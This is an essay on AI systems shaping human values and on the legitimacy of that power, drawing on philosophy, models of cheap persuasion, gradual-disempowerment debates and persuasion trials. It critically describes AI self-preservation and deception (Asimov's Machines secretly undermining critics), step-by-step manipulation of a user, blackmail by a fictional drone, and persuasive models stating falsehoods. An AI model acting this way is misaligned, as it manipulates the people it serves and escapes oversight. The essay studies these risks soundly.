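If an argument's conclusion is within £4,000 of Nadia's present figure, she accepts it and adopts the new figure. If it is further away, she decides that the argument must have gone wrong somewhere. This is a familiar habit, though the numbers are invented. The psychologists Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland used the term "latitude of acceptance" for the range of opinions a person finds tolerable.

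Suppose she hears the argument for strangers first. She accepts it, because it would move her by £3,000, from £5,000 to £8,000. She then rejects the argument for family, because it would bring her down by £6,000. If she hears about family first, she moves to £2,000 and then rejects the argument for strangers. Repeating either argument makes no difference, because she has already accepted one and still finds the other too extreme. The table shows how much she ends up giving to strangers, depending on where she starts.

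| Starting view | Strangers first, then family | Family first, then strangers |
|---|---|---|
| £3,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| £5,000 | £8,000 | £2,000 |
| £7,000 | £8,000 | £8,000 |

The two Nadias who started at £5,000 have heard the same arguments and know the same facts. Each can explain her view, and each thinks the other went wrong at the first step. Idealising them by adding information can't settle which view to prefer, because neither lacks any. A system that arranges the reading for a million people like her can determine, without lying, whether strangers get £8 billion or £2 billion.

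In this example, the order affects only people who start between £4,000 and £6,000. That limits the system's power over people with firm opinions, unless it can find arguments for positions in between. If Nadia had settled on £2,000, she would accept a good case for giving half, and the argument for strangers would then move her to £8,000. Adding the middle argument doesn't produce agreement either. If she keeps hearing all three, she may keep changing her mind, and her final view will depend on when the arguments stop.

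Presenting the original two together doesn't give a neutral answer. They pull her equally in opposite directions, so she might stay at £5,000, a third outcome that also depends on the choice of format. Tossing a coin for each person would stop the system from picking the total, which would be about £5 billion, but each person's convictions would then depend on chance.

Real people are less mechanical, but even experts can be affected. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman reported in 2012 that the order in which professional philosophers read a set of moral puzzles affected which general principles they endorsed afterwards. This happened within a single questionnaire, so it doesn't show that anyone's values changed permanently, but it does suggest that training in careful argument doesn't remove the problem.

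### Judging how a change came about

If reflection can lead people to different conclusions, a system might be judged by how it leads them there. Ammann (2023), in *1. Premise one*, starts from the claim that human values are malleable. In the next part of her argument, she proposes that how a change of values happens can make it legitimate or illegitimate, whatever the new values are.

Ammann's examples all involve people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he listens to jazz for several weeks until he enjoys it. Elsa joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommendation system keeps supplying videos of it. Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate, Elsa's illegitimate and Finley's somewhere in between. She judges each change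 by how far the person directed the process and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

Daniel's case draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard's account of aspiration, in which someone acts on a partial grasp of a value that she hopes to understand better. She can therefore change her values for a reason, which is hard to explain if every choice has to rest on values she already holds. A governing system can help Daniel aspire by giving him concert tickets and leaving him free to walk out.

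Ammann accepts that the test would forbid pressing a button that instantly made everyone in the world peaceful, since nobody could stop the change halfway. She is prepared to miss some improvements to avoid much worse changes. Whether she is right to accept this trade-off depends partly on how many wars the button would prevent, so the argument from victims applies here too.

Nadia's case is harder for the test because she chose to read both arguments and could have stopped at any time, so she seems to have directed the process herself. But the system had correctly predicted where each order would lead, and by the time she reached £8,000 she didn't want to turn back. She would need to know beforehand that reading them in the other order would convince her of the opposite. Even then, she might pick an order and end up just as certain, though she would have good reason to be less sure.

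### Changing the rule before changing the person

Franklin and colleagues approach the same question through people's preferences about how their preferences change. A woman might be happy to become religious through reading or a friendship but not through hypnosis, even if she ended up with the same faith. They think these preferences matter because approving of a result doesn't settle whether the method was acceptable. They cite the philosopher Ben Colburn's view that unconscious influence undermines autonomy because it leaves people unable to understand why they have the desires it gave them.

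Franklin and colleagues also challenge the usual picture of an ideal self as calm, consistent and fully informed. Some people feel that their real preferences come out in moments of strong emotion. A system that works out what such a person would want after a week of calm thought has overruled that person's view of when they think best. So the definition of an idealised preference depends on how people want to be idealised, though Franklin and colleagues add that a weak wish about how to be idealised shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary desire.

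A system can also change people's preferences about how they are influenced. Suppose Tom accepts influence through argument but objects to messages timed to suit his mood. The system gives him an honest argument that well-timed reminders help people keep their resolutions, and he agrees to try them. Once he is used to them, it sends a message on a lonely evening suggesting that it could adjust his mood directly, and he agrees to that too. Each step used a method that Tom accepted at the time, because the earlier steps had changed what he accepted. At the start, he would have refused to let the system adjust his mood.

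Holding the system to the rules Tom began with would stop the sequence, but it would also stop him from acting on what he learns about influence. He might discover that hypnosis cures his fear of flying and be unable to use it, because he distrusted hypnotists when he was twenty. It would be better to make the rules harder to change than the things they govern, as many countries do with their constitutions. For example, the system could be barred from raising the subject of new methods, and any request from Tom could wait until he had spent some months without the methods he had already accepted. This would give Tom a chance to object while he was less influenced, if he were still able to.

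Looking at the process has another advantage over asking people whether they approve of the result, because the process can leave a record outside their minds. Someone else can then read what the system sent Tom, in what order, and what it predicted he would do.

### Choosing what to enjoy

Tom at least had preferences when the system found him. Mark, in Greg Egan's story *Reasons to Be Cheerful* (1997), has to choose many of his from scratch. At twelve, he has a brain tumour that floods him with a natural opiate-like chemical, and he is happy even when he learns how ill he is. The treatment destroys the tumour along with the brain cells that let him feel pleasure, and he feels none until he is about thirty. Researchers then repair the damage with an artificial network based on the brains of four thousand dead people. Mark now enjoys whatever any of them enjoyed, which is nearly everything.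 To give him some tastes of his own, the researchers let him control how much pleasure he takes in each thing.

Mark has come surprisingly close to being the adviser that Sobel and Rosati thought impossible, at least when it comes to pleasure. He can appreciate the music of four thousand people, but this doesn't help him choose, because listening to more music won't tell him what to prefer if it all sounds wonderful.

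He still has some basis for choosing. He remembers what he liked as a boy, he knows that he has to earn a living and get on with other people, and he can see without consulting his pleasures that he shouldn't enjoy cruelty. Reasons like these rule out some settings but leave more than one open. When he chooses between two composers, he has nothing left to discover and has to decide. Carlsmith thinks everyone's reflection involves some decisions like this, which create a standard instead of finding one that was already there.

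A decision of this kind can still matter a lot to the person who makes it. Parents can have good reasons to reject most names for their daughter but no reason to prefer the one they choose over the others that remain, and a year later they can't imagine her being called anything else. Mark can change his settings later, but he will judge them with the tastes he gave himself. If the researchers had chosen for him, he would probably have thanked them for almost any setting, so they couldn't have learned from his thanks whether they had picked well.

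## The power to shape minds and the right to hold it

The researchers gave Mark the controls to his own pleasure. Suppose they had kept a second set and promised never to use it. They are kind people who keep their promises, and Mark's life goes exactly as it does in the story. Nobody has harmed or tricked him, and on reflection he would endorse every taste he has. Philosophers in the republican tradition would still object, because his tastes are safe only as long as the researchers choose to leave them alone.

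### The kindly master

Philip Pettit would call Mark's position domination. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argued that one person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices at will, even if he never does. He gives the example of a slave whose master is too good-natured to give orders. Pettit thinks it is absurd to call this slave free, since he depends on his master's mood and has every reason to flatter him. Yet anyone who defines freedom as being left alone has to call him free.

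A system that could rewrite its citizens' values but refrains is in the position of the master in Pettit's example. Its power may be worse than the master's, because it could also remove its citizens' resentment. A master can't do that, and resentful slaves sometimes revolt. However, Pettit's slave suffers partly because he knows he has a master. Citizens who had never heard of the system's ability wouldn't feel the need to flatter it, so an objection on their behalf would have to rest on their being subject to its power, not on how that feels.

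Pettit accepts some kinds of power over people. A drinker might give a friend the key to his drinks cupboard and tell him to return it only at a day's notice. If the drinker asks for the key tonight, the friend interferes by refusing, but he does so on the drinker's terms. By the same reasoning, a system could hold power over minds without dominating anyone if the people under it controlled how it used that power. But the system, unlike the friend, could change what people later ask for, which would make their control over it worth very little.

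Matthew Kramer and Ian Carter reply to Pettit that interference that is very unlikely takes away very little freedom. On this view, if engineers could show that a system would almost certainly never change anyone's values, its citizens would lose little freedom. Thomas Simpson objected in 2017 that any large enough group of your neighbours could gang up on you, so by Pettit's definition everybody dominates everybody, including the citizens who are supposed to keep the ruler in check.

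Simpson's objection suggests that domination comes in degrees. A thousand neighbours would have to agree to persecute you, and any of them could refuse or warn you, whereas an AI system able to edit minds could act alone in one night. Kramer and Carter's point is harder to answer, but it depends on an estimate that would have to stay accurate through every update to the system.

### Approval that the ruler produced

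Defenders of such a system could point out that people are happy to have it in charge. The circularity argument explains why this may not help them:

1. A ruler has a right to rule only if the people it governs accept its rule.
2. Their acceptance doesn't count if the ruler produced it.
3. A governing system that shapes minds produces the acceptance of the people it governs.
4. So their acceptance doesn't count, and the system can't get a right to rule from it.

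The system might govern better than any government in history, but its citizens' approval couldn't establish its right to govern.

The philosopher Bernard Williams supplied the main ideas. Aytac (2021), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, explains that Williams wanted to distinguish political rule from brute force. A tyrant who keeps order through terror has only replaced one danger with another, so a state must offer each of its subjects a justification that makes sense to them. Williams added what he called the critical theory principle, that acceptance "does not count if the acceptance itself is produced by the coercive power". A population that supports the government only because state television brainwashed it hasn't accepted anything in the relevant sense. Newey, in *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop*, describes the same worry, that people's willingness to accept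 a regime may be "an artefact of power".

Some critics think Williams's demand for a justification tacitly relies on liberal morality. Hall (2015) denies this in *Bernard Williams and the basic legitimation demand*. The dispute matters here because an AI system might persuade its citizens to give up liberal morality. If Hall is right, the demand would still apply, since it rests on the difference between governing people and overpowering them.

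Read literally, step 2 rules out good government as well as brainwashing. Suppose a system repairs a city's water supply and people support it because the water is clean. The system produced their support, but nobody would object to that. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Williams suggested asking whether people would give up a belief if they understood how they came to hold it. People who trust the system because of the clean water would still trust it, but those who trust it because it sent them comforting messages when they were lonely might not.

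A thorough enough system could defeat this test too, by shaping people so that they don't mind when they learn exactly how it made them loyal. Carlsmith's skilled brainwasher did much the same when he made people value paperclips. Someone the system hasn't shaped would then have to ask the question for them.

Aytac thinks the principle also disqualifies support that has nothing to do with domination. For example, a retired clerk might support his government because he is proud of its navy. The state has used its power on foreigners but never on him, and his pride is a by-product. The principle still disqualifies his support because it comes from the state's power. Aytac would narrow the principle to exclude only support that rulers obtain by dominating the people who give it. The narrower version would allow support from people who admire how a system handles criminals, but would still exclude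 support that a system gains by altering its supporters' minds.

Williams, as Aytac reads him, thinks domination requires someone to use power, whereas Pettit thinks having it is enough. So the circularity argument applies only to systems that do shape their citizens' minds, while Pettit's complaint also covers a system that could shape them but doesn't.

### What schools do

One objection is that every state shapes its future voters. Children learn the national anthem and a flattering version of history years before they can vote, and Aytac points out that compulsory schooling ultimately depends on threats, such as taking children away from parents who refuse. If step 2 rules out such shaping, no modern state is legitimate, and we learn nothing from the argument about AI systems in particular.

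Governments can use schools to build support for themselves. China introduced new politics textbooks province by province from 2004, which allowed Davide Cantoni and colleagues to compare students who had used them with students who hadn't. They reported in 2017 that the new books had made students think better of China's government and less of free markets. But schooling often fails to build such support. Forty years of socialist education didn't stop East Germans from bringing down their government in 1989, although Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln found that long afterwards they still favoured state provision more than West Germans did.

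Whether pupils can later oppose the people who taught them is a better test of a school's legitimacy than how much influence it has or whether that influence favours the state. A girl who learns to read from a patriotic primer can also read a banned pamphlet. Her parents and the opposition can read the primer. Her teacher may not believe it and let that show. The government that commissioned it can lose an election to people who learned from it.

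AI tutors could remove most of these protections without anyone intending to. If a single system teaches every child, and teaches each one differently, there is no primer for the opposition to read and no sceptical teacher. The system would be closer to ordinary schooling if it kept records of its lessons and children also learned from people it didn't control. It would also be reassuring if its former pupils sometimes rejected it. If none ever did, the system might be governing very well, but its citizens would have no good way to tell.

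### Rule by algorithm

Much government by software doesn't try to change anyone's mind, but the philosopher John Danaher argued in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that it can still undermine legitimacy. By "algocracy" he meant a situation in which algorithms limit how far people can take part in and understand public decisions. Suppose a computer refuses a man's disability claim on the basis of a score that no official can explain. The score may be more accurate than the official's judgement, but the man can't argue with it. He can only trust or distrust the office, which doesn't help him find a mistake. Danaher doubted that closer human review would be enough, but he didn't think that giving up such systems was realistic or clearly desirable, since they may make better decisions.

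In his 2023 Tanner Lectures, Seth Lazar applied similar questions to platforms. A platform stands between people and governs how they deal with one another, for example by deciding whose posts they see. Software can also enforce a rule by making it impossible to break, so nobody can disobey it and defend that choice in public. Lazar distinguishes what power is for, how its holders use it and whether they are the right people to hold it. A company might reduce bullying by fair and published methods and still lack the authority to decide how a hundred million people talk to each other. Clicking "agree" is weak evidence that its users validly consented, because few read the terms and many would lose customers or friends by refusing.

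### When persuasion gets cheap

In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) uses a mathematical model, with no data, to study what rulers would do with public opinion if AI made it cheap to change. Each year, circumstances determine which of two policies the ruler wants, and the ruler needs the support of half the public to carry it out. The ruler can pay to shift opinion, but the cost rises steeply with the number of people whose minds must be changed.

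Suppose, purely for illustration, that getting its way is worth 1 to the ruler each year, and that moving a share *x* of the public takes resources worth 25*x*². The ruler would then move at most 20 per cent for a single decision, because that takes resources worth exactly 1. Say 65 per cent of people support a wealth tax, which the ruler also wants this year. The ruler has already won, but there is an even chance that it will want to scrap the tax next year. Bringing support down to 50 per cent would then take 0.56, so if the ruler does nothing now, it can expect to use 0.28. If it instead uses 0.06 this year to turn 5 per cent of the public against its own policy, the expected amount for next year falls to 0.13, and the total is 0.19.

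Kunievsky proves that a lone ruler in this model either leaves opinion alone or moves it towards an even split, because a divided public is the cheapest to steer. Cheaper persuasion speeds up the move towards a split. This holds whatever the ruler's motives. A benevolent ruler whose view of the public good changes with circumstances has the same reason to keep people divided, so good intentions are not a reliable safeguard.

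Kunievsky then adds a rival who wants the opposite policy and takes turns in power. An even split is now risky because the rival can tip it just as cheaply. The ruler may prefer to raise support for the tax to 70 per cent, where reversing it would cost the rival as much as it was worth. But if the cost of persuasion falls from 25*x*² to 4*x*², the rival would find it worthwhile to move up to half the public, and only unanimous opinion would be safe. Rivalry therefore keeps opinion settled only while persuasion is expensive. At the lower cost, opinion in Kunievsky's simulations drifts to an even split, as it does under a lone ruler.

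The model leaves out a great deal, including the possibility that citizens persuade one another, notice the campaign or resent it. It describes an incentive for the ruler, but real publics might punish a ruler who acted on it.

China already regulates the values that AI systems express. Its interim measures on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires them to uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony, democracy and freedom. It also forbids content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. The rule governs what systems produce and isn't evidence that anyone's mind has changed. But if a student asks a chatbot whether the Communist Party should rule, the Party has constrained the answer by law, so the student's agreement would be poor evidence for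 its right to rule. The requirement is at least public, whereas a company that trained the same preferences into a model privately would be harder to criticise.

### A society that keeps its old values

A society can lock in its values even if no ruler wants it to. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. Each assistant learns its user's values and, through constant use, pulls the user back towards the values it has learned. Meanwhile, circumstances change, and people gradually learn which values suit the new circumstances.

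If circumstances change at a steady speed *v*, each person ends up a fixed distance behind them:

lag = (*v* / *w*) × (1 + *α* / *λ*)

Here *w* is how fast people learn from their circumstances, *α* is how strongly the assistant pulls, and *λ* is how fast it updates its picture of the user. The paper's default settings for *v* and *w* are 0.002 and 0.05, which give these results for a single user:

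| Assistant's pull (*α*) | Assistant's updating speed (*λ*) | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 |

A strong pull towards an outdated picture of the user makes the lag six times as long. People in the model keep using the assistant anyway, because they judge it by whether it agrees with them. When Tomašev and colleagues simulated a sudden upheaval, the strongly influenced population stayed badly adapted and kept using its assistants throughout.

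Part of this follows from the assumption that assistants pull people towards their past. The model also assumes that each set of circumstances has a set of values that fits it best, and that people do better the closer their own values are to that set. Tomašev and colleagues say that this second assumption isn't an ethical claim, and that resisting society can be a moral duty. A German whose assistant had kept pulling him back to the tolerant opinions he held in 1928 would have been badly adapted to 1938, but he would have been a better man. So the model supports the claim that fixed alignment slows change, whether for better or for worse. Assistants that update faster would reduce the lag, but they would also adapt quickly to a user whom someone else was manipulating.

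### Losing influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their societies even if no AI system ever tried to seize it. Governments, markets and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't function without people. A state needs taxpayers, clerks, soldiers and police officers, and the police might refuse to fire on a crowd. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to listen to them less. If AI systems did most of the work, every state could end up in that position.

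Culture has had a similar limit, since a belief that ruined everyone who held it would tend to die out with them. Kulveit and colleagues think this limit would weaken if AI systems could create and spread beliefs without human help. Remedies in one area can also cause trouble in another. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people stay fed but come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them.

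People might keep the vote and a good standard of living even as they lose power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of meaningful influence with no realistic way to get it back. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests how this process might begin with individuals. People working with AI assistants could outcompete people working alone, even if their work expressed their own values less and less.

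The essay *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* gives reasons to doubt most of this. It argues that if wages disappeared, human owners would still collect profits, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned. People with money would still decide what culture was worth paying for. The leaders of a few powerful states and companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and there are few enough of these leaders to strike a deal. The essay therefore concludes that power would be much more likely to end up with a small group of people than to be lost by everyone, unless the AI systems had aims of their own. It adds that handing decisions to well-aligned systems might be a good thing, since people are often selfish and incompetent.

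*The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* replies that good advisers may not solve collective problems. If several states in an arms race all had brilliant AI diplomats, the diplomats might negotiate peace or find cleverer ways to threaten each other. It leaves open which they would do.

The critic also tries to build the most convincing version of the argument, which relies on the shaping of people's minds. In this version, people come to accept AI systems pursuing their own aims and stop caring about what happens in twenty years. They choose assistants that play down the danger, and hardly anyone wants the truthful advice that is still on sale.

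Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios describe people who watch their own decline and do nothing. The scenarios include feedback that worsens the decline but omit feedback that slows it, such as political movements, open conflict and people's ordinary tendency to resist pressure once they notice it. This objection seems right about the early stages, when people still mind what is happening. It is less reassuring about later stages, because resistance depends on attitudes that the systems may be changing.

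Even the outcome the critic considers more likely would not reassure a republican, because the few people who owned the systems that shape everyone else's minds would be masters in Pettit's sense, however well they behaved.

### Machines that manage and Minds that refrain

In Asimov's *The Evitable Conflict*, four Machines run the economy of a peaceful and prosperous Earth. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, notices small failures. A canal in Mexico is behind schedule, a Spanish mercury mine is producing too little, and there is too much steel. He suspects that members of the Society for Humanity, who distrust the Machines, are ignoring the Machines' instructions in order to discredit them, and he wants to outlaw the Society.

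The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells Byerley not to bother. She thinks the Machines expected the disobedience and are allowing just enough damage for the culprits to lose their influential jobs. The Machines are forbidden to harm humanity, and they have concluded that losing them would harm it, so they protect themselves first. They won't explain any of this, because it might hurt people's pride. Byerley is appalled that humanity has lost its say in its own future. Calvin answers that humanity never had a say, because economic forces and wars always determined its future.

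Her answer resembles Skinner's and has the same weakness. Unlike wars and slumps, the Machines anticipate their critics and remove them. Byerley's ban on the Society would have been harsher than anything the Machines do, but the Society could have fought it in court, whereas an engineer who loses his post over a late canal thinks he has had bad luck. If opponents keep losing influential positions, public opinion will probably become friendlier to the Machines without any persuasion.

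Iain M. Banks's Culture is a rich and free society under very powerful machines called Minds. They run the ships and artificial worlds where people live, and could read anyone's thoughts, but by custom they don't. In *Excession* (1996), a ship called the Grey Area breaks this custom to investigate a genocide. Other ships shun it and call it by an obscene nickname.

By Pettit's standard, the Culture's citizens are still dominated, because the Minds could drop their custom against reading people's thoughts. The custom still gives citizens some protection, since a Mind that breaks it loses the respect of its equals, and many Minds would have to change their views before it disappeared. But it doesn't cover other ways of controlling people. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a drone blackmails a champion game player into a dangerous mission, apparently on behalf of the Culture's intelligence service,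 without needing to read his thoughts.

### Rivals, challenges, audits and exits

The Minds partly check one another, which suggests having several governing systems instead of one. Rival systems help most when they expose each other's tricks. In Kunievsky's model, however, they may compete to shift public opinion. Two systems could also share an interest in citizens who don't question AI. Kulveit and colleagues add that when one institution influences another, it can make the second worse as easily as better, as when the tobacco industry spent money to sway both politicians and public attitudes.

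A right to challenge decisions before someone who can reverse them is closest to what Pettit wanted. It would help the disability claimant if the reviewer could understand the score, but not Asimov's engineer, who doesn't know there is anything to challenge. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how such a right could weaken. Human deliberation looks slow and expensive next to software, so institutions delegate more, and people get less practice at judging decisions until they can no longer contest them. One precaution would be to keep some decisions in human hands even when software is quicker, as many countries do with juries. Outsiders should also be able to bring challenges, because people won't challenge a system that has made them content.

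Audits can find influence that nobody has complained about, but auditors would have to repeat them regularly. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that an AI adviser gains power as its user stops second-guessing it. An audit before launch might correctly find that no single answer could do much harm, but that finding might become outdated as the user's trust grew. Auditors would also have to examine the people as well as the answers. They could compare how often officials overrule the system this year with how often they did five years ago, or compare a town that uses it with one that doesn't. Auditors shouldn't get most of their information from the system they are auditing.

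A right to leave gives a ruler some reason to treat people well, and those who leave can describe the place from outside. But the economist Albert Hirschman observed in 1970 that the first to leave are often those who would have complained most effectively. East Germany took advantage of this in 1976, when it let the dissident singer Wolf Biermann tour in the West and then refused to let him back in. A governing AI system could remove its critics more kindly, by offering them a pleasant place to live elsewhere.

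The right is also of little use to people who can no longer manage without the system or have nowhere else to go. Groups have left the Culture over policies they disliked, including a faction that refused to fight in its great war. Nobody can leave the Machines' economy, because it covers the Earth. A country outside the system would give dissenters somewhere to live and give auditors a population whose minds the system hadn't shaped.

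## How far present AI systems change what people believe and value

Auditors can find people whom today's AI systems haven't shaped without looking in a foreign country, because many people still rarely use these systems. Researchers can also pay a few thousand people to talk to a chatbot, randomly assign what it argues for, and measure what changes. Such trials partly test whether an AI system could change people's minds enough to matter, which the worries about consent, manipulation and domination all depend on.

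The results are easy to misread unless we distinguish between beliefs, values, attitudes to particular issues, and actions. Suppose Priya believes that rent control leads to fewer new flats. She opposes rent control, which is an attitude, though she values fairness more than economic growth. Last week she signed a petition, which is an action. A chatbot might change any one of these without changing the others.

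### Arguing with debate champions

The largest trials measure attitudes. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran experiments with 76,977 UK adults, most of whom chatted with one of 19 language models. Each model was told to persuade the person of a set position on one of 707 political issues, and people rated their agreement out of 100 before and after. Those who talked to a March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved nearly 12 points further toward that position than people who had no such conversation.

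Giving the models information about the listener raised their persuasiveness by less than half a point on average. Some techniques borrowed from psychology, such as fitting the argument to the listener's moral outlook, did worse than a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The most effective instruction was to supply plenty of facts and evidence, but the changes that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The models persuaded more by making many claims, some of them false, than by exploiting the listener's particular weaknesses. On Klenk's account that can still be manipulation, if the developers select claims for their effect and ignore whether they are true.

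*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI systems with human persuaders. They involved 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether their partner was human. One group of persuaders was made up of 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about a non-political topic did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The AI systems' lead was 5.6 points over the best performers in an online persuasion tournament, 5.9 over professional canvassers and 8.2 over ordinary members of the public.

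Many of the debaters came back for eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI system would have said at each point. They still lost by 4.1 points. They matched it only when the researchers held it to human speed and length. Normally it answered in under a second with nearly 300 words, while the debaters had taken about a minute and a half to write 54. An unrestricted AI conversation contained about 37 checkable claims, compared with about 12 in a restricted one. People changed their views more when they heard more claims, and they were poor at noticing errors. Their sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of what it told them was false. The AI system's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it says, so it may not carry over to a speech or a dinner conversation.

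### What is left months later

In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again, and 2,782 people from the three attitude experiments rated the same issues, typically about ten months after their conversation. Among these people, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had preregistered the original trials but not this follow-up, though the decline is too large to be an accident of the analysis. In the 2025 trials, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month.

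Changes to factual beliefs may last longer. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2024 that discussing the evidence with GPT-4 lowered believers' confidence in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and that the effect was just as large two months later. Costello and other colleagues have since found that models can also talk people into conspiracy theories. The results for ordinary political facts are less dramatic, with Lennart Luettgau and colleagues finding in 2026 that chatbots increased people's political knowledge about as much as their own internet searches did. Internet search is a useful comparison because most people who ask a chatbot about politics would otherwise have looked elsewhere.

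People's actions don't simply follow their attitudes. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) report two experiments with 14,779 people. Conversations with AI systems raised the rate of signing real petitions by 19.7 percentage points, but the researchers found no evidence that the conversations that changed attitudes most also changed behaviour most.

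In the trial with canvassers, each person could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI system raised the average gift by 21 pence, whereas talking to canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity raised it by about 7 pence. When the researchers offered the same people another £1 about four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect. But influence on an action can matter even if it fades, because the charity keeps the money and the signature stays on the petition. In Kunievsky's model, a ruler who needed public support only on the day of a vote would lose little if that support faded afterwards.

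### Do conversations change values?

Values are harder to study than attitudes, and the experiments on them are smaller. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), 200 adults wrote advice on three dilemmas and filled in a questionnaire about their values after each one. Before advising on the second dilemma, some discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, while the others read a fixed answer that combined the output of all three models. The conversations temporarily shifted people's priorities towards more personal values. Because both groups received AI output, the experiment measures the effect of conversation rather than the effect of using AI in general.

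*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) concludes that discussing moral dilemmas with a model that has a moral leaning changes people's own moral views. The study used one model that favoured moral duties and another that favoured good consequences. People judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the models a week later, and judged them again two weeks after that. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) also conclude, in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, that a short exchange can have a lasting effect.

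These findings don't necessarily conflict, because someone can change her mind about a type of dilemma without changing what matters most to her. For example, a woman might come to think it right, in a hypothetical case, to sacrifice one stranger to save five. To show that her values have changed, researchers would also want to know whether she treats her sister, her colleagues or her money differently.

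The table shows how long the main effects lasted.

| What changed | Soon after the conversation | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a conspiracy theory | About a fifth lower | About the same after two months |
| Attitude to a policy (2025 trials, GPT-4o) | About 10 points | 36–42% of the effect left after one month |
| Attitude to a policy (2026 trials) | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after about ten months |
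| Gift to charity | 21 pence more per £1 | No detectable effect on a new gift after 4.5 months |
| Order of a person's values | More personal | Shift was temporary |

### Finishing people's sentences

All the persuaders in those trials argued openly for a position. Hidden influence is harder to study ethically, a problem University of Zurich researchers ran into when they secretly posted AI-written comments on a Reddit forum. Writing assistants offer another way to study it. A person starts a sentence, the software suggests an ending, and the person presses a key to accept it.

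Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side, and it changed both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, found the same in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. Their topics included the death penalty and whether people convicted of serious crimes should be able to vote, according to *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, Science News' March 2026 article on the published version. Most participants didn't notice the bias.

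Warning people about the bias didn't reduce its effect, whether the warning came before or after they wrote. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* also reports that the suggestions moved people more than ready-made arguments for the same position did. One explanation is that people come to believe what they have written themselves. These findings suggest that disclosure may not make AI influence harmless. But people were surveyed right after writing, so the surveys don't show whether the new opinions lasted.

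*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how an AI assistant can influence people without getting them to accept views they reject. Participants took up only ideas they agreed with and developed them in their own words and with their own experiences, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. Nadia was in a similar position when the system chose the order of her reading. The study wasn't designed to establish cause and effect. Its assistant was also deliberately opinionated, so a more neutral one might have much less influence.

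A writing assistant can also misrepresent people whose opinions stay the same. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 2,939 people write about politics with and without AI help and showed the results to 11,091 readers. The writers seemed more opinionated, competent and privileged when they had AI help. The writers objected to many of these distortions but preferred the AI-assisted text even when they knew about them. A government that relied on AI-assisted letters to find out what the public wanted would get a distorted picture, and so would an AI system that learned people's values from such writing.

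### A week of conversations with Claude

While experiments show what AI systems can do when researchers tell them to persuade, *Who's in Charge?* examines what happens when people use an assistant for their own purposes. Researchers from two other institutions and Anthropic, which makes Claude, studied 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for signs that a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their own values.

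To protect users' privacy, software read the conversations. One Claude model discarded those of little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe potential for each kind of distortion. For example, failing to correct a mistaken statistic counts as mild potential for distorting reality, and confirming someone's delusion counts as severe. Where the potential was at least moderate, the model also looked for signs that the distortion had happened, such as regret or an action based on a false belief.

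| Kind of distortion | What severe potential looks like | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The assistant confirms that the government is plotting against the user | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement | The user trusts only the assistant's moral guidance | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | None detected |
| Action | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.1% | 0.018% |

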